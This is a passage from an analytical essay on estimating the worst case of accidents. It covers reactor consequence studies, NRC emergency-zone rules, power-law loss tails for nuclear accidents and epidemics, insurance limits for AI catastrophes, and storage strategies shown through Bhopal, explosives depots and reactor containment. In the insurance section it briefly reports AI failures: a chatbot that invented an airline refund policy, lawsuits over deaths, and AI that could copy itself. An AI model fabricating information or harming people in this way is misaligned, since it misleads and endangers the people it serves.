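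SOARCA's lower numbers are due more to physics. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of a reactor core melted but very little radioactive iodine got out, because most of it stayed in water or stuck to surfaces inside the plant. SOARCA's analysts modelled such processes in detail and found that containments would usually fail later and leak less than CRAC-II had assumed. The delay also gives people time to leave, and the analysts assumed that 99.5% of those within ten miles would. In one modelled accident, a long power failure at Peach Bottom with no successful emergency repairs, the average person within ten miles had roughly a one-in-10,000 chance of dying of cancer as a result. For 100,000 people that would mean ten deaths, but the study reported only individual risks, not a total.

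Real accidents partly support both the high and the low estimates. Fukushima released a few per cent of its reactors' caesium, which is close to SOARCA's range. Chernobyl, which had no containment building of the American kind, released about 30%, so a very large release is possible. Radiation sickness killed 28 of Chernobyl's workers and firefighters within months but none of the people living nearby. CRAC-II's highest figures require a large release, dense population and very bad weather together. The later studies were probably right to lower the estimates of how much escapes from a reactor with a strong containment. But some of the apparent fall from 100,000 to zero comes from reporting averages and individual risks instead of a maximum.

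### What "credible" leaves out

SOARCA also generally studied a sequence of failures only if it was expected at least once in a million years of a reactor's operation, or once in ten million if it let radioactive material bypass the containment. Analysts need some cutoff, but the excluded sequences can together be much more likely than any one of them. Fifty different sequences, each with a chance just under one in a million per year, have a combined chance of nearly one in 20,000 per year.

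The NRC has previously had to correct its list of events that plants must handle. A reactor's design basis did not originally include the loss of all alternating-current power, known as a station blackout. The physics of a blackout had not changed when the agency wrote a separate rule to cover it, but studies and operating experience had persuaded the agency that a blackout could matter. A loss of power later led to the meltdowns at Fukushima.

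The boundary may now move in the other direction. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which told the NRC to focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". The agency responded in July 2026 with a proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, that would define "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event" for reactor licensing generally. Draft guidance would sort events largely by how often the first failure is likely to happen. The NRC acknowledges that analysts could exclude some events altogether if they judge them "non-credible".

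There is a reasonable case for this, because a company that designs every component for extremely rare events spends money that might prevent more harm elsewhere. NRC (2026), which announced the proposal, quoted the agency's chairman, Ho Nieh, on the need to remove "unnecessary conservatism". The agency would keep its existing rules on blackouts. It would also still require a calculation that assumes a substantial release of radioactive material from the fuel, which offers some protection if the list of causes is badly chosen. However, the calculation counts the effect of safety features, and for ordinary reactors it starts with a release into the containment, so it does not show what would happen if the containment failed.

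An event can also drop out of the analysis because a rule expires, even though the event could still happen. Designers of new American reactors have had to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026) reports that this requirement will lapse in April 2027 unless the NRC extends it.

### Using calculated doses to draw emergency zones

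Authorities plan for prompt protective action, including evacuation, within about ten miles of a large American reactor, and for protecting food and water within about 50 miles. Both distances come from a 1978 analysis of large reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) created an alternative rule, 10 CFR 50.160, for small modular reactors producing less than 1,000 megawatts of heat, reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, and some facilities that do not generate power.

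A company using this alternative calculates where people outdoors or at home might receive more than 1 rem (0.01 sievert) over 96 hours. Assuming a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that dose adds about a one-in-2,000 chance of dying of cancer. The calculation accounts for how likely each accident is, what escapes and when, and the weather. The emergency zone covers the area where the dose could exceed this level and where people would need prompt protection planned in advance. If no such area lies beyond the fence, the zone can end at the fence, and the NRC does not have to approve plans for evacuating the neighbours. NuScale, which designs small reactors, has a method that could produce this result. World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* reports that the method is meant to give the public the same protection as the ten-mile zone at existing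 plants.

When the NRC was still developing the rule, Utility Dive reported that critics, including some regulators, worried about smaller zones. Part of the difficulty is that the 1-rem line is easy to mistake for a limit on how severe an accident can be. The NRC says that it is not a dose limit and that companies need not prove that every accident stays below it outside the zone. The agency also says that the calculated distance can vary by kilometres at doses below 25 rem, so the uncertainty may be larger than a zone less than two miles in radius. Emergency workers can extend their response beyond the boundary during an accident, but they would be less prepared to work there.

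The executive order of 2025 did not itself change the zones. In March 2026 the NRC finalised licensing rules for advanced reactors that let companies choose between the older emergency requirements and the 2023 alternative (Nuclear News, *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule*, 2026). The July proposal would open the dose-based method to reactors of every size, with zones generally between two and ten miles. For reactors producing less than 300 megawatts of heat, the zone could end at the site boundary without an extensive analysis of their own. The proposal would also abolish the fixed 50-mile zone for food and water, although plants would still need plans to protect both. The final version was expected in December (Nuclear News, *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A*, 2026). As of late October, the first major change to reactor rules under the order, which concerned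 the use of government test data, had only just become final (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d*, 2026).

The NRC bases the smaller zones on SOARCA and several later analyses, and points out that evacuations can hurt people. This evidence is fairly good for early deaths, since SOARCA found almost none even among people who stayed behind. It is weaker for cancer, because SOARCA's estimates assumed an evacuation of the full ten miles. The NRC also compares its zones with the three to five kilometres that the IAEA recommends for the area where people act before a release from a large reactor. But the IAEA also recommends a second zone, extending to 15 to 30 kilometres, where authorities prepare urgent protection.

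The same proposal would allow reactors in more densely populated areas if an assessment of the risks and benefits to society justified it, though the NRC would keep its general preference for sparsely populated sites. A small reactor near a city might hold a tenth of a large one's inventory but have ten times as many people close by, and the simple calculation would then give the same number of cancer deaths for both.

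## Estimating the largest loss from past accidents

To calculate a dose, analysts need to know how much hazardous material is present and have some idea of how it would escape. For many accidents, they have neither piece of information. A company that wants to know how much a software failure could cost has no material to measure, but it may have a list of what earlier failures cost. Statisticians can use such a list to estimate how far a future loss might exceed the largest one recorded.

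An estimate of the largest loss depends mostly on how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. Extreme heights become rare so quickly that nobody expects to find a four-metre adult by measuring more people. Accident losses are often more like wealth, where the richest person in a town may have a hundred times the average and the richest person in a country may have a million times the average.

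### Power laws and the tail exponent

Many records of large losses roughly follow a power law, in which the chance that a loss exceeds some size x is

P(loss > x) = (u/x)^a

Here u is the smallest loss counted, and a is the tail exponent, which measures how quickly large losses become rarer. A loss ten times as large is 100 times as rare if a is 2, but only about three times as rare if a is 0.5.

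The formula also gives a rough size for the worst of n accidents. Each accident has a chance (u/x)^a of costing more than x, so on average n(u/x)^a of them will. That number equals one when x = u × n^(1/a), and the largest loss is usually somewhere near this value. If the smallest loss that counts is $1 million, the results are:

| Tail exponent | Largest of 10 losses | Largest of 100 | Largest of 1,000 |
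|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about $3 million | $10 million | about $32 million |
| 1 | $10 million | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 0.5 | $100 million | $10 billion | $1 trillion |

An industry with an exponent of 0.5 has probably had a $10 billion accident by the time it has had 100 accidents. If conditions stay the same, there is an even chance that the next 100 will include one worse than the largest so far, which managers might well have treated as the worst case. This is because the largest of all 200 is as likely to come in the second half as in the first. The exponent doesn't affect that chance, but it determines how much worse the new record is likely to be. With an exponent of a, a loss that beats the old record has an even chance of being at least 2^(1/a) times as large, which is 1.4 times for an exponent of 2 and four times for an exponent of 0.5.

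When the exponent a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite. To see why, sort the losses into bands, each covering losses twice as large as the one before. Moving up a band doubles the size of the losses and divides their number by 2^a. If a is above 1, the number falls faster than the size grows, so each band adds less to the average than the last and the total is finite. If a is exactly 1, every band adds the same amount, and if a is below 1, each adds more than the last. In both cases the sum grows without limit because there is no largest band. Real accidents have finite costs, but the average of the losses so far keeps jumping upwards as new record losses occur, so it is a poor guide to what the next decade will cost.

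### The cost of nuclear accidents

Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, applied these methods to 174 accidents in the nuclear power industry between 1946 and 2014. They counted any unintended event that killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage, including accidents at mines and fuel plants. The cost of each accident included property damage, clean-up, evacuation, lost output, fines and legal claims, plus $6 million for every death.

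Accidents costing at least $20 million became less frequent per reactor after the 1970s, then levelled off at about one a year worldwide. The median cost also fell, from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the largest losses got worse. Before 1980, very large losses were rarer than a power law would predict, whereas losses since then fit a power law with an exponent of about 0.55. Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island, such as better simulators and emergency instructions, may have suppressed moderate accidents but not extreme ones.

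Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 accidents. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) gives its cost as $170 billion. When the exponent a is below 1, the largest loss is roughly 1 − a of the total, so a 60% share suggests an exponent of about 0.4, even lower than the fitted exponent.

The fitted exponent gives a rough idea of how often to expect another accident as costly as Fukushima. The chance that an accident costing at least $20 million reaches $170 billion is (20/170,000)^0.55, or about 0.7%. At the upper end of the estimated accident rate, there are about 1.2 such accidents a year, so one as costly as Fukushima should happen about once every 120 years. Wheatley and colleagues got 75 years, because they used an exponent of 0.4 for losses above $1.1 billion. They had found that the four largest releases of radiation were far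 larger than the pattern of smaller releases would predict. They call such outliers "dragon-kings", and suspect that beyond some point an accident can no longer be controlled. If so, extrapolating from small accidents will underestimate the large ones. The evidence for this is thin, because it comes from only 15 releases, and the corresponding test on costs is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

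With an exponent below 1, calculating an average yearly cost also requires assuming a maximum loss. The average is about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if the maximum is ten times higher. Past losses show no sign of clustering below a ceiling, so the record gives no reason to prefer either figure. Wheatley and colleagues point out that New York and Zurich are fairly close to nuclear plants, and that losing either city's property could cost tens of trillions of dollars.

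Some nuclear experts reject this approach. They argue that every reactor is different and that the industry repairs each weakness an accident exposes, so past accidents are not representative of future ones. After Fukushima, for example, designers worked on ways to cool a reactor for long periods without alternating-current power. Wheatley and colleagues reply that insurers' other customers also learn from their accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in those customers' losses. This is a good reply about how often accidents happen, because there are dozens to count, but a weaker one about the size of the largest, because a single event accounts for most of the total loss. Wheatley and colleagues also admit that their forecasts are extremely uncertain, and that in 2015 it was too early to tell whether the changes made after Fukushima had reduced the risk.

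### Deaths in epidemics

Records of epidemics go back much further. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, collected death toll estimates for 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. Nearly all were natural outbreaks rather than accidents, but they give some idea of how bad an escape from a laboratory could be. The median death toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. For epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people, Cirillo and Taleb estimated an exponent of about 0.62.

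Taleb (2020) points out in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that growth by multiplication can produce a tail like this even when growth rates vary only moderately. If an epidemic grows twice as fast for the same length of time, its total growth factor is squared, so a thousandfold increase becomes a millionfold one.

Unlike the cost of a reactor accident, the death toll of an epidemic has an obvious upper limit, because no disease can kill more people than there are. This is an unconditional limit, though hardly a reassuring one. It also means that the true average cannot be infinite, even if the data look as though it is. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by stretching the scale. They replaced each death toll Y with approximately

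−H × ln(1 − Y/H)

where H is the world population, which they took as 7.7 billion. This hardly changes the death tolls in the historical record. For example, 100 million becomes 100.7 million. Close to the limit it changes them enormously, so that 7.6 billion becomes about 33 billion and the whole population becomes infinity. The stretched numbers have no maximum, so a power law can describe them. Cirillo and Taleb fitted one and then converted the result back to real deaths. For epidemics above the 200,000 threshold, this gave an average of 20.1 million deaths, compared with 13.9 million in the historical record. They call the higher figure a "shadow mean", because it includes disasters that could happen but have not happened yet.

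The shadow mean depends on the limit as well as the data. Lowering the limit to a tenth of its value would reduce the mean by more than half.

The exponent is also uncertain, because only about 25 epidemics were above the threshold. The standard error that Cirillo and Taleb report implies a 95% range from roughly 0.4 to 1.7, and the upper part of that range gives a finite average even without a limit on deaths. Their result held when they randomly changed every death toll by up to 20%, ten thousand times. That is a useful check against errors in the historical records, but it does not make up for having so few large epidemics.

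A power law may not be the right curve. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) found that the same 72 epidemics also fit a lognormal distribution very well. In a lognormal, the logarithm of the death toll follows the familiar bell curve, and the average is finite. The comment's best power law, fitted from about 33,000 deaths upwards, has an exponent of 0.344. The two curves are almost the same over the range of the historical record but differ beyond it. The fitted lognormal gives a chance of about one in 400 that an epidemic on the scale of these 72 kills more than a billion people, while the fitted power law gives about one in 60. No recorded epidemic came close to that death toll, so we can't tell from the record which estimate is more accurate.

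### When nothing has happened yet

A new technology may have had no accidents to fit a curve to, but a clean record still limits how frequent accidents are likely to be. Suppose laboratories of one type have operated for a combined 300 years without an escape. If each laboratory had a 1% chance of an escape per year, the chance of that record would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher risk would make the record even less likely, so statisticians give 1% a year as the 95% upper confidence limit.

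By the rule of three, when n trials produce no events, the 95% upper limit on the chance per trial is about 3/n. If p is the chance per trial, the chance of no events is close to e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The trials must be independent and alike, so a laboratory that starts working with a more contagious virus cannot simply include its earlier years in n.

The limit falls so slowly that the laboratories would need to run for three million years without an escape to show in this way that the chance of one is below one in a million per year.

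The rule of three gives no information about the size of an accident. Three hundred years without an escape are equally consistent with an escape that would infect one technician and an escape that would start a pandemic. When there have been some accidents, the rule can put an upper limit on the share of them that are very large. If an industry has had 100 accidents and none cost more than $10 billion, up to 3% of its accidents might still exceed that figure by any amount.

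### What insurers call the probable maximum loss

Many insurers decide how much money to keep for a bad year using a figure called the probable maximum loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) defines it as the largest loss an insurer could reasonably expect from a single catastrophe over a given period. A common version is the loss with a 1% chance of being exceeded in a year, and another uses a 0.4% chance.

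Losses can exceed the probable maximum loss, despite its name. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one loss above the one-in-100-year figure is about 40%, and the figure does not show how large that loss might be. The choice of benchmark matters much more when the tail is heavy. Moving from one in 100 to one in 250 multiplies the probable maximum loss by about 1.6 if the exponent is 2, but by about five if it is 0.55. Estimates also depend on other assumptions. Wheatley and colleagues' estimates of the nuclear industry's total yearly loss at the one-in-100 level ranged from $54 billion to $332 billion, depending on the accident rate and whether they allowed for dragon-kings.

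Insurers can also overlook an entire kind of event when they estimate losses. Before September 2001, American insurers usually covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, although earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost them $32.5 billion. Afterwards, Trout reports, the price per dollar of cover for Chicago's O'Hare Airport rose more than 275-fold. Trout concludes that insurers price known dangers fairly well, even with little data, but are bad at pricing those they have not thought of. Life insurers, who had planned for pandemics, coped with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers took heavy losses.

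### Why insurers need a maximum

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists six conditions that make a risk insurable, condensed from a set that Baruch Berliner proposed in 1982. One is that the maximum possible loss is bounded. Without such a bound, an insurer cannot know how much capital it needs to pay its claims.

When losses have a very heavy tail, insurers also can't make their total claims more predictable by selling more policies. Pooling works for car insurance because crashes are numerous and each is small compared with the total. When the tail exponent a is below 1, the total of n losses grows about as fast as the largest of them, in proportion to n^(1/a). With an exponent of 0.5, an insurer that doubles its business collects twice as much in premiums but faces roughly four times the claims. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting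 the Agent Economy*, warn that insurance for AI agents could have this problem if nobody controls the largest losses.

Insurers usually cap their own losses by writing a limit into the policy, which lets them cover a hazard whose worst case nobody knows.

### Insuring advanced AI

Trout used the largest existing policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators, to estimate how much insurance an AI company could buy. A single policy covers a few billion dollars at most, and a company that combines several might reach $20 billion. The limit for AI catastrophes would probably be much lower. After talking to insurers, Trout expected that a few might offer hundreds of millions of dollars of cover, at a price of 6–10% of the policy limit. Insurers would probably not offer much more than $500 million.

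The 2026 report considers the size of the whole catastrophe rather than one company's cover. Cristian Trout and colleagues think private insurers could handle losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain. As a rule of thumb, they judge losses above $50 billion almost uninsurable without governments. Fukushima cost more than three times that, and they put American losses from COVID-19 at about $20 trillion. They are more hopeful about insuring everyday failures of AI agents, and believe businesses could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Trout, the lead author of both studies, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in that market.

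A failure at a company that supplies AI models to many others is especially hard to insure because it could affect thousands of policyholders at once. Leung and colleagues judge that it does not meet the condition that the maximum loss be bounded, because the number of customers is large and still growing. They found no publicly described product that would cover an insurer for the combined claims.

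All these figures describe how much money insurers could put up, not how much harm AI could do. There is hardly any loss data for estimating that harm. Trout found almost no relevant claims or court cases. Trout and colleagues add that any records would quickly go out of date, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete unaided has been doubling about every four months. They also report that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from policies that do not mention AI, so insurers have not priced it and may not know they have it.

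The little data available on AI accidents resembles the nuclear record after 1980. Between 2023 and 2025, an index of incidents involving advanced AI roughly doubled each year while an index of usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. The worst incidents seemed to get worse, from a chatbot that invented an airline's refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the data on incident rates are noisy and mix very different events. The apparent rise in severity is based on a handful of examples, and nobody has fitted a tail exponent to AI losses.

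Trout and colleagues want insurers to make up for the missing records by testing AI systems directly and modelling catastrophes in advance. Nuclear insurance offers some encouragement. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 years of operation, while the government's main estimate at the time was once in 20,000. According to Trout, a later review of actual events showed that the insurers had been closer. But the insurers were estimating how often accidents would happen. They had much less need to know how bad an accident could be, because their policies limited what they would pay.

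### A limit on the payout

A policy limit caps the insurer's loss but does not reduce the harm. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (Gomes, 2026) offers a comparison with software subscriptions. Some AI services stop working when a customer reaches a weekly limit, but a loss that passes the limit on an insurance policy keeps growing, and the policyholder has to cover the rest. If the policyholder cannot pay, the victims or taxpayers do.

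Trout and colleagues write that under American law, private insurers cover about the first $500 million of a reactor accident's cost, the nuclear industry as a whole covers about the next $13 billion, and the government covers costs beyond that. An accident as expensive as Fukushima would use up the insurers' and the industry's money with more than 90% of the cost still to pay.

Insurance can still reduce harm indirectly. The insurers who cover American reactors employ nuclear engineers, inspect the plants and charge more for those they consider riskier. Trout wants governments to create a similar system for AI by requiring the leading developers to carry at least about $2 billion of catastrophe cover. One objection is that limiting the insurer's payout weakens the incentive to be careful. Trout replies that the effect should be small if the limit is high enough, because beyond some level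 of damage neither insurers nor developers would take many extra precautions anyway. That may be true of precautions that make accidents less likely. But an insurer with a $2 billion limit pays the same for a $200 billion accident as for a $2 billion one, so it has no financial reason to pay for a measure that would only reduce the larger loss to the smaller one.

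## Shrinking, spacing and enclosing the hazard

The owner of a dangerous stock can make an accident smaller by holding less of the stock, spreading it out or putting a barrier around it. Holding less is the most reliable method because it doesn't depend on anything working during the accident. Spreading the stock out works as long as a failure in one store cannot start a failure in the next. A barrier is the least reliable because it has to withstand whatever heat and pressure the accident produces.

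### Holding less

On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate (MIC) at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. MIC is a toxic liquid that boils at 39°C and gives off heat when it reacts with water. Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, says the tank held 41 tonnes of MIC and 450 to 900 kilograms of water entered it. The contents heated to more than 200°C, a safety valve opened, and gas escaped for about two hours.

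The plant had equipment to prevent this, but hardly any of it was working. The refrigeration had been off since June, so the MIC was at 15–20°C instead of about 0°C. Company executives admitted that this broke Union Carbide's own standards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm Calls ‘Deliberate’ Act Possible in Bhopal Disaster*. Somebody had disconnected the temperature alarm. The scrubber, a tower that neutralises escaping gas with caustic soda, was on standby, and the flare that should have burned off the gas was down for maintenance. A curtain of water sprays was too weak for a leak that large.

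The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) reports that close to 3,800 people died immediately. An estimated 100,000 to 200,000 more suffered serious illness, disability or early death.

Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, had suggested a different approach seven years earlier. In 1974 an explosion at a chemical works in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. The plant converted only 6% of its raw material each time the liquid went round, so it had to keep a huge amount of flammable liquid circulating. In a 1977 lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak", Kletz argued that companies should try to remove such hazards before adding equipment to control them. Engineers now call this inherently safer design. Besides holding less of a dangerous material, they can replace it with a milder one, use it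 at lower temperatures and pressures, or simplify the plant to give operators fewer chances to make mistakes.

MIC was an intermediate at Bhopal, made in one step of the process and used up in another. In Chemical Processing's *Bhopal Leaves a Lasting Legacy* (2009), Kletz wrote that storing it was convenient but not essential. If the plant had used the MIC as fast as it made it, the worst leak would have been a few kilograms from a broken pipe, about a ten-thousandth of what was in the tank. The plant had stopped making MIC six weeks before the accident but still had tonnes of it in storage.

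A smaller stock would have helped however the water got in, which was disputed. Union Carbide thought somebody might have added it deliberately, or that it might have come from pipes workers were washing. The company could also have avoided MIC for at least one of its pesticides. The Bhopal plant used it to make carbaryl, which Union Carbide had made without MIC at its plant in Institute, West Virginia, until 1978.

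Kletz says that many companies cut their stocks of such chemicals within a year of the disaster. DuPont, which had been buying MIC from the Institute plant, developed a process that made MIC and turned it into pesticide almost instantly. But the plant continued to store MIC. In the early 1990s its owner calculated that the worst leak would release 253,600 pounds (115 tonnes). The gas could threaten lives up to nine miles away and cause serious or lasting harm up to 28 miles away.

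The plant's managers kept up to 200,000 pounds of MIC because demand varied widely. Farmers need different pesticides in different seasons, and the plant's daily use of MIC ranged from 5,000 to 100,000 pounds. The stock let the plant meet this demand without constantly stopping and restarting the MIC unit. In 2009 Bayer, which by then owned the plant, decided to cut the maximum stock by 80%. An 80% cut from 200,000 pounds would leave about 18 tonnes, a little under half of what was in the tank at Bhopal. Bayer gave up making MIC at the plant in 2011, after residents sued to delay a restart.

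The National Research Council points out that inherently safer design can put "an absolute upper bound" on how much escapes from a site. A small tank gives a firmer bound than a storage limit that workers have to follow. However, the bound applies only to the chemical being limited. A plant that replaces a toxic solvent with a flammable one reduces the risk of poisoning but increases the risk of fire.

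### Spacing it out

An army cannot make ammunition on demand, so it has to keep a large stock. In July 1926 lightning started a fire in a store at the US Navy's Lake Denmark depot in New Jersey. The store exploded about five minutes later (Zehrt, 2026, *Development and Technical Bases of US Department of Defense Intermagazine Distances*). Fires set off large explosions in two more buildings over the next 25 minutes, and smaller ones continued for three days. The accident destroyed about 200 buildings and killed 21 people. It would probably have killed more if it had not happened after working hours on a Saturday. In 1928 Congress made the Army and Navy follow New Jersey's rules for spacing out explosives.

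The modern version of the rule, in the Department of Defense Explosives Safety Board's *Defense Explosives Safety Regulation 6055.09* (2025), is

D = K × W^(1/3)

Here D is the distance in feet, W is the weight of explosive in pounds, and K depends on what needs protecting and how much damage is acceptable. The formula uses a cube root because a blast spreads through a volume, and volume grows with the cube of distance. Eight times as much explosive therefore produces the same pressure at only twice the distance.

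Suppose that K is 50, the value the board uses for the distance between houses and very large stores. The cube root of a million is 100, so a store of a million pounds must be 5,000 feet from the nearest house. If the owner divides the stock among eight separate stores, each holds 125,000 pounds. The cube root of 125,000 is 50, so each store needs only 2,500 feet. (The board uses a K of 40 for stores below 100,000 pounds, so the real advantage of small stores is slightly greater.)

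People at these distances are not completely safe. The blast pressure there is about 0.9 pounds per square inch, more than six times the pressure of a 90-mile-an-hour wind, and would break most windows facing the explosion.

The eight stores count as separate only if an explosion in one cannot set off the others. If the owner cannot show this, the regulation requires adding all the weights together, and the required distance goes back to 5,000 feet. This makes physical sense because if stores of this size explode within about a fifth of a second of each other, their blast waves can merge into one as strong as the wave from a single million-pound explosion.

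Explosives stores can be much closer to each other than to houses. For 125,000 pounds in ordinary buildings above ground, the minimum gap is 550 feet, or 300 feet with an earth bank in between. At 300 feet the blast would still destroy an ordinary building and kill the people in it, but the bank would stop the fast, low fragments that could set off the next store immediately. The bank gives much less protection against burning debris falling from above and starting a fire, and it was fire that spread the accident at Lake Denmark.

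Storehouses covered with earth do better, and the military has tested them at full size. In 1945 engineers in Idaho blew up 250,000 pounds of munitions in a concrete store 185 feet from another. The second store had minor damage and its contents did not explode. The next year they doubled the charge to 500,000 pounds. The walls of the nearest store cracked, but the munitions inside did not move. In a 1971 test at a K of only 2, the explosion forced a neighbouring store's doors inward and damaged its munitions, but they did not explode.

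These tests give much better evidence than anyone has for the worst reactor accidents, which nobody can stage, but it applies only to the designs tested. In a later test of an older, weaker design, the blast hit the front wall 60% harder than the engineers had expected, and the wall and door failed. Because the earlier tests showed that an explosion would stay in one store, the military allowed larger stocks. It doubled the limit for one of the stronger stores from 250,000 to 500,000 pounds, which made the worst possible accident there larger.

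Spacing can also fail because people move closer. Kletz attributed the high death toll at Bhopal to a shanty town that had grown up near the plant. Keeping everyone at a safe distance is hardly possible anyway when a gas can cause serious harm 28 miles away, and the Institute plant had a university next door.

The Institute plant also had too little space between its own hazards. In 2008 a vessel there exploded and killed two workers. According to the National Research Council, debris hit an MIC tank about 70 feet away, which was surrounded by a protective steel mat. The tank normally held about 17 tonnes of MIC.

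### Enclosing it

A reactor needs a certain amount of fuel in one place to run, so engineers enclose the whole reactor in a containment building, an airtight shell usually made of steel and thick concrete. If a pipe breaks, the hot water inside it turns to steam. The building gives the steam room to expand, sprays or pools of water condense it, and valves close the pipes that pass through the walls. Radioactive material then has time to settle on surfaces, dissolve in water or decay. Iodine-131, which can cause thyroid cancer, loses half its radioactivity every eight days.

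At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The instruments showed that the valve was closed, so the operators did not realise what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water. Part of the core melted, but the containment building held. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about one millirem (0.00001 sievert), a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray. Their doses add up to 20 sieverts. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that means about one death. The building still held 43,000 curies of radioactive krypton when workers vented it 16 months later. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays per second.)

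The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had no containment building. It released about 380 million curies, compared with at most 13 million at Three Mile Island. This ratio of about 30 understates the difference, because Three Mile Island released almost entirely gases such as krypton and xenon, which drift away and hardly react with anything. Chernobyl's release included 43 to 52 million curies of iodine-131 and 1.6 to 3 million curies of caesium-137, which contaminates soil for decades. About 335,000 people had to leave their homes permanently, and estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000 to 90,000.

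The containment building was not the only reason for this difference. Chernobyl's reactor exploded and then burned for days, while at Three Mile Island the core stayed inside its steel vessel and water trapped much of the iodine. A containment building might not have survived the explosion at Chernobyl.

Overpressure is one of several ways containment can fail. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and unless something removes the heat, steam and gas build up until the containment shell leaks or breaks. After Fukushima lost power, the pressure in three containments rose above their design limits. Operators can open a vent to save the shell, but this releases radioactive gas. At Bhopal, the safety valve likewise kept the tank from bursting by releasing the poisonous gas inside.

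Radioactive material can also escape even when the shell is undamaged, if a pipe that runs through the wall breaks on the outside and its valves stay open. Large pipes usually have two valves in case one sticks open.

Another hazard is hydrogen, which forms when the metal tubes around the fuel get hot enough to react with steam. At Fukushima it leaked out of the containments and exploded in the buildings of three reactors. Even so, Fukushima released a much smaller share of its caesium than Chernobyl did, so a containment that fails late or leaks slowly can still be worth having.

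Containment therefore limits an accident only under certain conditions, as American reactor engineers had learned in 1966. Laboratories that handle dangerous viruses also use sealed barriers, and around 1990 the owner of the Institute plant considered putting a "bubble" over the whole MIC unit.

### More sites, more accidents

Dividing a stock has a cost. Every new site needs staff, maintenance and deliveries, and is another place where something can go wrong. Suppose that 1,000 people per square mile live right up to the fence of an explosives store, because nobody enforces the distance rule. Suppose also that every store, large or small, has a one-in-1,000 chance of exploding each year, and that the eight smaller stores are too far apart to affect the same people. If K is 50, the results are:

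| | One store of 1,000,000 pounds | Eight stores of 125,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of the danger area | 5,000 feet | 2,500 feet |
| People in the danger area of one explosion | about 2,800 | about 700 |
| Chance of at least one explosion in 50 years | about 5% | about 33% |
| Expected explosions in 1,000 years | 1 | 8 |
| Expected number of people affected in 1,000 years | about 2,800 | about 5,600 |

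Dividing the stock into eight small stores makes the worst accident a quarter as large. But if each store is as likely to explode as the single large one, there are eight times as many accidents, so the expected number of people affected doubles. For that number to stay the same, each small store would have to be half as likely to explode as the large one.

Whether that is realistic depends on what causes the accidents. Lightning can strike a small store about as easily as a large one, so eight stores would have nearly eight times as many lightning accidents. But if most accidents happen when somebody drops a shell, the number of accidents depends on how many shells people handle in total. Each small store would then have an eighth of the large store's risk, and the expected number of people affected would fall from 2,800 to 700.

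Storing less of a hazardous chemical at a plant can increase the danger from transporting it. The National Research Council gives the example of a plant that switches to a smaller storage tank and then has to take deliveries by truck instead of by rail. A rail car holds about ten times as much as a truck, so the plant needs about ten times as many deliveries. A spill could happen anywhere along the route, probably far from the plant's leak detectors and the workers who know the chemical best. The smaller tank would make people near the plant safer but put people along the road in more danger.

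A smaller stock may also force a plant to stop and restart more often, which has its own risks. The 2008 explosion at Institute happened while workers were restarting a unit after an upgrade. They were short of time and had bypassed safety devices.

Dividing a stock is therefore most justified when a single accident could be too large to recover from. A country might reasonably accept more small explosions to rule out one that would destroy a city. If a stock could damage a few buildings at most, the extra accidents may well do more harm than dividing it prevents.

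Some ways of storing less hazardous material avoid this trade-off. DuPont's process left no large tank of MIC to leak. It also removed the need for deliveries, because DuPont made the MIC where it used it.

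## Hazards that multiply after they escape

Keeping a smaller stock of a contagious virus does little to limit an accident, because a single infected worker can start an epidemic. The size of the accident depends mainly on the reproduction number, which is the average number of new cases that each case produces. The same is true of a computer worm or an AI system that could copy itself.

### When an outbreak stops by itself

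Suppose that one laboratory worker catches a virus with an R of 0.8. On average the worker infects 0.8 other people, they infect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and each round is smaller than the last. The average total, counting the first worker, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

Multiplying every term of the sum S by R gives the same list without the first 1, so RS = S − 1, and therefore S = 1/(1 − R).

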